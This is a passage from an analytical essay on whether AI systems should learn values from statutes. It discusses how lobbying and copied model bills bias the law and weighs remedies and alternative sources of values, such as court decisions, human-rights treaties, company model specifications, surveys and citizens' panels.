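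One suggested response is to limit AI's role in lawmaking and leave the important decisions to humans. That would preserve the authority of the resulting laws but do less for their value as evidence, since human legislators also had the final say on all 12 copies of the asbestos act.

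## Ways to reduce the bias, and how other sources of values compare

A developer who wants an AI system to learn values from statutes can try to correct for lobbying by excluding the laws that lobbies wrote, giving those laws less weight or interpreting them differently. The developer can also stop using statutes as a source of values and treat law only as a minimum standard of conduct. Each of these remedies requires someone to make judgments that Nay hoped to leave to legislatures, so it also matters whether courts, companies, surveys or treaties would be better sources of values.

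### Deleting or merging copied laws

The most mechanical remedy is to compare statutes with known model bills and delete any that match. Based on the ALEC figures, this would remove only about 0.7% of enacted laws, and a longer list of model bills from many groups would raise the share to between 1% and 2.5%. Most of California's sponsored laws would probably remain, because there would be no published draft to compare them with.

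Deleting laws that match interest groups' published drafts can make the bias worse. Suppose two trade associations on opposite sides of an issue have each written ten state laws, but only one publishes its drafts. The filter deletes that association's laws and keeps its rival's, so the system learns only the rival's view. Groups that knew about the filter would also have a reason to hide or reword their drafts.

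Some of the deleted laws, such as the copied acts against human trafficking, would be good evidence. A developer could keep those by deciding, group by group, whose drafts to trust. But each decision, whether about the American Heart Association, the labor unions or the Chamber of Commerce, would be a political judgment.

Elhauge calculated how error-prone judicial review can worsen a fairly good legislative record. In his example, legislatures get 80 laws out of 100 right, and judges who may strike down any of them are right 60% of the time. The judges strike down 12 of the 20 bad laws, but also 32 of the 80 good ones, which leaves 60 good outcomes instead of 80. Review helps only if the judges are right more often than the legislatures were, so Fellner's expectation that stricter review will improve economic regulation depends on courts meeting that condition.

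The test is easier for a filter that only deletes laws, because a deleted law leaves a gap, whereas Elhauge counts striking down a good law as a bad outcome. With the same error rate, 56 laws would remain, 48 of them good, so the share of good laws would rise from 80% to about 86%. But the system would lose 32 good laws, and something else would have to fill those gaps.

Merging copies is safer than deleting them. The developer keeps one version of the asbestos act for learning values and counts the 12 enactments as slightly more than one judgment. The developer doesn't have to decide whether a lobby wrote a text, so the method works equally well for the Uniform Commercial Code. The only choices are how similar two texts must be to merge them and how much weight to give the later votes. Merging is probably worth doing in every case, but it corrects only the overcounting, and the remaining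 version of the act still reflects a preference for making dying claimants wait.

### Weighting laws by what they reveal

Nay proposes weighting each law by its "expressive power," meaning how much it reveals about what citizens value. Nay calls the weighting method an important open research area and suggests that it might consider a law's age, since recent laws may reflect current attitudes better. It might also consider whether a law expresses the views of historically marginalized groups, because past injustice can leave parts of the law out of date with what people now think.

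A law's age is an ambiguous guide to whether the public supports it. Caughey and Warshaw found that state law matches majority opinion better on old issues than on new ones, but an old law may have been forgotten rather than widely accepted.

Nay also points to existing techniques for making machine learning fairer. Developers can alter the data before training, adjust the model during training or correct its predictions afterward. Any of these could apply a set of weights once somebody has supplied them.

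A simple scheme shows how hard that is. Let each law's weight be

weight = process score × public support.

The process score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the legislature's vote reflected an informed and independent judgment. Public support is the percentage of people who favor the law, which depends on whether the baseline is present opinion, informed opinion or opinion after deliberation. The table applies the scheme to five invented laws, using invented figures. Each of the last three columns gives support first and then the resulting weight.

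| Law | Author of the draft | Process score | Present opinion | Informed opinion | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on texting while driving | Legislators | 0.9 | 90% → 81 | 90% → 81 | 90% → 81 |
| Cap on rent increases | Legislators | 0.8 | 70% → 56 | 45% → 36 | 50% → 40 |
| Right to open group homes for disabled people in any neighborhood | A charity | 0.6 | 40% → 24 | 50% → 30 | 80% → 48 |
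| License for barbers | A barbers' association | 0.5 | 60% → 30 | 40% → 20 | 40% → 20 |
| Waiting period before injury lawsuits | An insurers' association | 0.3 | No opinion | 50% → 15 | 30% → 9 |

The texting ban ranks first under every baseline, but the group-homes law ranks fourth if the baseline is present opinion, third if it is informed opinion, and second if it is opinion after deliberation. The law's weight doubles from 24 under present opinion to 48 after deliberation, so a system trained with the present-opinion weights would side with reluctant neighbors more often than one trained with the deliberation weights. The charity looks like a lobby that got its way against the majority if the baseline is present opinion, but like a group that helped the legislature reach a decision most people would come to accept if the baseline is deliberation.

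Weighting laws by present opinion gives the waiting period no weight, because nobody has an opinion about it. The developer could drop the law or use another baseline, and either choice would affect what the system learns about injured people.

The method also depends heavily on the support figures. A developer who had them for every law could train the system on them and ignore the statutes. But nearly all laws lack such figures, so in practice the developer would have to rely mostly on the process score. Outsiders could check that score against drafting files, hearings and votes, but few states publish records as full as Wisconsin's drafting files or California's bill analyses. The score would also give little weight to a copied law against trafficking, even though nearly everyone accepts the law's basic message.

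### Reading laws narrowly or for a public purpose

A developer could also leave the collection unchanged and change how the system interprets it. Elhauge lists Jonathan Macey and Frank Easterbrook among the legal scholars who saw interest groups' power as a reason for courts to defer less to legislatures. Macey's *Promoting Public-Regarding Legislation Through Statutory Interpretation* (1986) applied this idea to how judges read statutes. According to Elhauge, one of Macey's proposals was that judges should read a statute narrowly if it departs from the common law, the body of rules judges have built up case by case.

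An AI system that read statutes narrowly where they depart from the common law would confine the asbestos act to the claims the act names, since the common law doesn't generally make an injured person seek money elsewhere before suing. The system wouldn't extend the act to a union's hardship fund. But the same method would also narrow laws against sex discrimination, because the common law let employers refuse to hire women. Those laws are some of the best evidence of public values in the statute book.

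Another approach is to read a law in light of the public purpose it declares. A system could then learn from the asbestos act only its supporters' principle that nobody should collect twice for the same loss. This method relies on the public sharing the declared purpose, but a lobby can write the purpose clause too. When a law has several purposes, someone also has to decide which one counts, and a reader with strong views about lawsuits can easily choose the one that fits those views.

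Elhauge warns that making favorable laws harder to obtain can backfire, because organized groups may lobby more and the extra cost can increase their advantage over the general public. For example, if AI systems read laws narrowly, a trade association could pay lawyers to spell out every application it wanted, but tenants or patients who had barely managed to get a short bill passed could not.

### Rules that many legal systems share

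Nay suggests looking for "cross-cultural universals in legal systems" as common ground for human values. If nearly every country forbids murder, theft and fraud, no single lobby can be responsible. This method excludes the asbestos act, the barbers' license and almost every other product of local lobbying. It also requires less judgment than weighting, although someone still has to decide whether two countries have the same rule.

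Using only the rules that many legal systems share would add little, because they agree mainly on rules that a language model will already have learned from other texts. Where they disagree, as on the length of a prison sentence or what a landlord owes a tenant, the method gives no answer. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a rule is good. Many legal systems permitted slavery for centuries, and many gave husbands control of their wives' property. Countries also inherit or borrow law from one another, so a hundred similar statutes may reflect only a few independent judgments. An industry that gets a rule into a trade treaty can put the same text into the laws of dozens of countries.

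Searching for rules common to democracies and dictatorships is also in tension with the rest of Nay's argument, which says that statutes reflect citizens' values because legislators need votes. If dictatorships have the same rule, elections can't be what ties it to citizens' values. Nay acknowledges that the approach is "premised on law from democracy," but limiting the search to democracies would make it a weaker test of what all humans share.

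### The objection that a filter replaces the legislature's values

All of these remedies face the same objection, which is that a developer lacks a legislature's authority to decide which laws a society should have. If the developer deletes some laws, discounts others and reads others narrowly, the system learns the developer's opinion of the law. That opinion would also appear to come from a democratic process, which could make it harder to challenge than one the developer stated openly.

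Elhauge's work on baselines strengthens the objection. He argues that interest group theory can't show that citizens share whatever standard a reformer uses to call a group too influential, even if that standard is majority rule. A fully informed majority would vote for any single law that favored it, but might reject majority opinion as the test for all laws, since each of its members will sometimes be in a minority. So a developer can't assume that the public would approve of weighting laws by public support.

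One good reply is that a system can give the asbestos act almost no weight as evidence of values and still obey it exactly, so the legislature keeps its authority over what people must do.

The second reply is that leaving the data alone is also a choice. A system that counts the asbestos act 12 times has a weighting scheme, even though nobody chose it. Developers already decide which texts to repeat and which duplicates to remove. Nay also writes that ethics should "guide data selection and processing in legal informatics," so even the original proposal allows for the developer's values.

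These replies justify some filtering, but the political problem remains, because one company's weights could influence the answers that millions of people receive. The company could at least publish the weights and its reasons, so that people who disagreed could say which laws they thought it had treated unfairly. It could easily defend merging copies in public, but it would struggle to defend a list of which advocacy groups it trusts.

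### Law as a lower bound

Bias would fall most if the system stopped inferring values from statutes and treated law only as the lower bound that Kolt and colleagues describe. Repealing or blocking a law would then not change the system's values, and a lobby that wins a favorable statute would gain no advantage in disputes the statute doesn't cover.

Treating law as a minimum also suits the limits on what law can do. Free speech protections prevent American legislatures from banning many kinds of cruel or misleading speech. A system that read statutes as evidence of people's values might take the absence of such a ban as a sign that people don't mind cruelty, while a system that treated law as a minimum would draw no conclusion from it. Nay concedes that public law contains more prohibitions than positive goals, so it's unclear how far it can guide an AI system in choosing what to pursue on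 society's behalf.

If AI systems strictly obeyed the law, any requirements won by lobbying, like those in the asbestos act, would keep their full effect. Strict obedience has other drawbacks too. Kolt and colleagues mention drivers who break the speed limit in a medical emergency, which the public and lawmakers implicitly accept. They also argue that people's ability to resist a law is sometimes valuable, as in civil disobedience. Allowing for such cases means somebody has to decide when a system may make an exception.

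This remedy therefore keeps organized interests' preferences out of the values an AI learns by no longer using statutes as a source of those values. The developer still needs to know what a good assistant should do in situations the law doesn't cover. Nay would object that law, if "properly parsed," still offers the most legitimate account of societal values available to a computer. One way to test this claim is to ask, for each source of values, who can influence it, how much money or effort that takes, and whether anyone would notice.

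### Court decisions

Courts seem harder to lobby than legislatures, because a judge hears both sides, gives reasons in public and can't take a campaign contribution from a party in return for a ruling. But the parties decide which disputes a court can rule on. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguished "one-shotters," such as a person injured in a car accident, from "repeat players," such as the insurance company on the other side. Both care about the money at stake in a case, but a repeat player also cares about the rule, because it will be back in court with similar cases.

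A repeat player therefore benefits from settling cases that might produce a bad rule and fighting those that might produce a good one. Suppose an insurer faces 100 similar lawsuits, and judges would decide half of them in its favor. Its lawyers predict each result with 80% accuracy and offer to settle whenever they expect to lose. They fight 40 of the 50 cases the insurer would win and 10 of the 50 it would lose. If every claimant who is offered a settlement accepts it, courts decide 50 cases and the insurer wins 40 of them. Anyone who learned from the published decisions would conclude that the law favors insurers 80% of the time, although judges would have decided only half of the 100 cases for the insurer.

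Galanter presented his argument as speculative, but he cited evidence for some of the behavior he described. In his figures from the 1960s and early 1970s, the federal government appealed about a tenth of the defeats it could have taken to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, slightly more than the two-thirds won by appellants in general. Being selective therefore doesn't seem to have raised its success rate much, though it did let the government choose which questions the Court would answer. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* reports that a large body of research has since confirmed repeat players' relative success in court. However, repeat players can win more cases without tilting the rules in their favor, and any such tilt is harder to measure.

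Galanter also gives several reasons the tilt may be limited. Most lawsuits aren't about what the rule should be. Claimants' lawyers share information about settlements, which influence later cases much as precedents would. An insurer's staff may fight a large claim that the company ought to settle, because a big payment would hurt their careers.

Some economists hoped that courts would correct themselves. Paul Rubin argued that people harmed by an inefficient rule lose more than others gain from it, so they have more reason to keep challenging it. He concluded that bad precedents should disappear even if judges decide at random. According to Elhauge, Rubin later acknowledged that this theory has a weakness, because people who each lose only a little have no more reason to pay for a lawsuit than for a lobbyist.

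Influencing courts through settlements is expensive, since the insurer has to pay 50 claimants to keep their cases away from a judge. It is also hard to see, because a case that settles leaves no ruling for an AI system to learn from. Still, courts and legislatures don't have exactly the same weaknesses. Elhauge notes that some groups are better at organizing protests and others at hiring good lawyers. Agreement between a statute and a long line of court decisions is therefore better evidence for a value than either alone.

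### Human-rights law

International human-rights law is probably the hardest of these sources for a company to influence. Governments negotiate the treaties, advocacy groups lobby those governments, and changing a treaty requires the consent of many states. The treaty texts and the lists of countries that have accepted them are public.

Human-rights law also partly answers the objection about filtering, because a developer who discounts a statute that conflicts with a treaty is applying a public standard that governments agreed on. That standard could help with a tax law that burdens a powerless minority, where correcting for lobbying does nothing because the majority approves of the law.

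But the standard is too general to settle most of the questions lobbies care about, so the developer would have to derive answers from broad terms such as dignity or a fair hearing. Not everyone accepts the standard either. In a passage Nay quotes, the paper on Delphi, a system that predicts people's moral judgments, concedes that even the Universal Declaration "may not be acceptable for all."

### Specifications written by AI companies

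The main alternative in use is a document that an AI company writes for its own models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior." Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, which it revised in 2026, and Google has a usage policy that forbids using its systems for unlawful activities.

These companies are organized interests themselves, with a stake in how the public thinks about copyright, liability and AI regulation. A trade association has to persuade a sponsor, a committee, two chambers and a governor, but an AI company can put its preferences into its own specification with some staff time. Outsiders' influence depends on the company's willingness to listen. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* attributes an earlier update partly to external feedback, but OpenAI decided which suggestions to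 adopt.

A specification is more open than a lobbied statute in that everyone knows who wrote it. Readers can also follow its changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list those of August 18, including clearer principles on how the assistant should relate to teenagers, guidance on false or unsupported premises, and a new section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits." A company can revise a specification faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which is useful for correcting mistakes but worrying if the company wants to serve its own interests.

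A written specification only partly determines a model's behavior. Kolt and colleagues report that many leading reward models, which score a system's answers during training, aren't public, so outsiders can't easily check whether training followed the specification. They also find the guidance in specifications thin in places. The 2025 Model Spec they cite, for instance, explains the principle "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios. If a manager asked whether a hardship fund should make a sick man wait, the model's answer would depend mostly on what it had learned elsewhere.

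Nay argues that law has a commercial advantage over ethics, because companies want to avoid liability and will pay for systems with legal knowledge. That is a good reason to expect companies to build systems that obey statutes, but it gives them no reason to build systems that learn values from statutes, since nobody can sue a company because its assistant applies a different standard of fairness from the legislature's.

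Nay is right that company specifications have less authority than statutes. Voters can't remove the people who write them, and customers can only switch to another company, which has written its own. The comparison is less clear on accuracy. An AI company has far more influence over its specification than any lobby has over the statute book as a whole, but it may have no stake in asbestos trusts, while the act's backers had a large one.

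### Surveys, raters and citizens' panels

A survey of randomly chosen people has a great advantage over a statute because organizing doesn't get a group extra places in the sample. A lobby can still try to change what people have heard about an issue, or pay for a survey with a question that favors its side, as the Goldwater Institute did. Publishing the question and the sponsor makes that kind of bias easier to detect.

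Surveys still leave important choices to whoever runs them. In work that Nay cites, Seth Baum lists three: whose views to include, how to identify them, and how to combine them into one view to guide an AI system. Legislatures also make these choices, but by rules that a court can enforce. Nay is right that a survey has no comparable authority. Surveys are also nearly useless on subjects that people have never thought about, including most of the provisions that interest lobbies.

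Paid raters are a much worse record of public opinion. The company chooses them, writes their instructions and can bind them to secrecy through nondisclosure agreements. Outside groups and the public would both find it hard to influence the raters or learn what they had been told. Some researchers collect judgments from more varied groups, which helps with the question of whose views to include, but the other two choices remain.

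A few projects have asked members of the public to deliberate and draw up principles for AI systems. Kolt and colleagues call these rare exceptions to a general lack of public participation in alignment. How easily a lobby could influence such a project depends on how participants are chosen. If anyone can sign up for a panel of 1,000, a trade association could fill 200 places with its members' employees in a week. If the organizers choose the 1,000 at random, an association whose members make up one adult in 10,000 would get a tenth of a seat on average. The association would then do better to influence the organizers, who pick the expert witnesses and turn the discussion into written principles. Recording the sessions and publishing the briefing materials would make that influence harder to hide.

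Nay rejects a "council on AI ethics" as "not even remotely practical," because every affected person would have to accept its decisions. No legislature meets that standard, and Nay doesn't ask statutes to meet it. A fairer test is whether a panel would give a better account of people's values than the asbestos act does, and it probably would. Its members would hear from patients and insurers and would know that the act delays payment, which some of the legislators who voted for it may not have known.

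Nay's claim is much stronger on authority and coverage. A panel can consider perhaps a few dozen questions a year, while American states enact roughly 19,000 laws. The panel's conclusions also bind nobody, including the company that paid for it. If the members decided that dying claimants shouldn't have to wait, the company could leave that principle out of its specification, and the man with mesothelioma would still have to follow his state's law.
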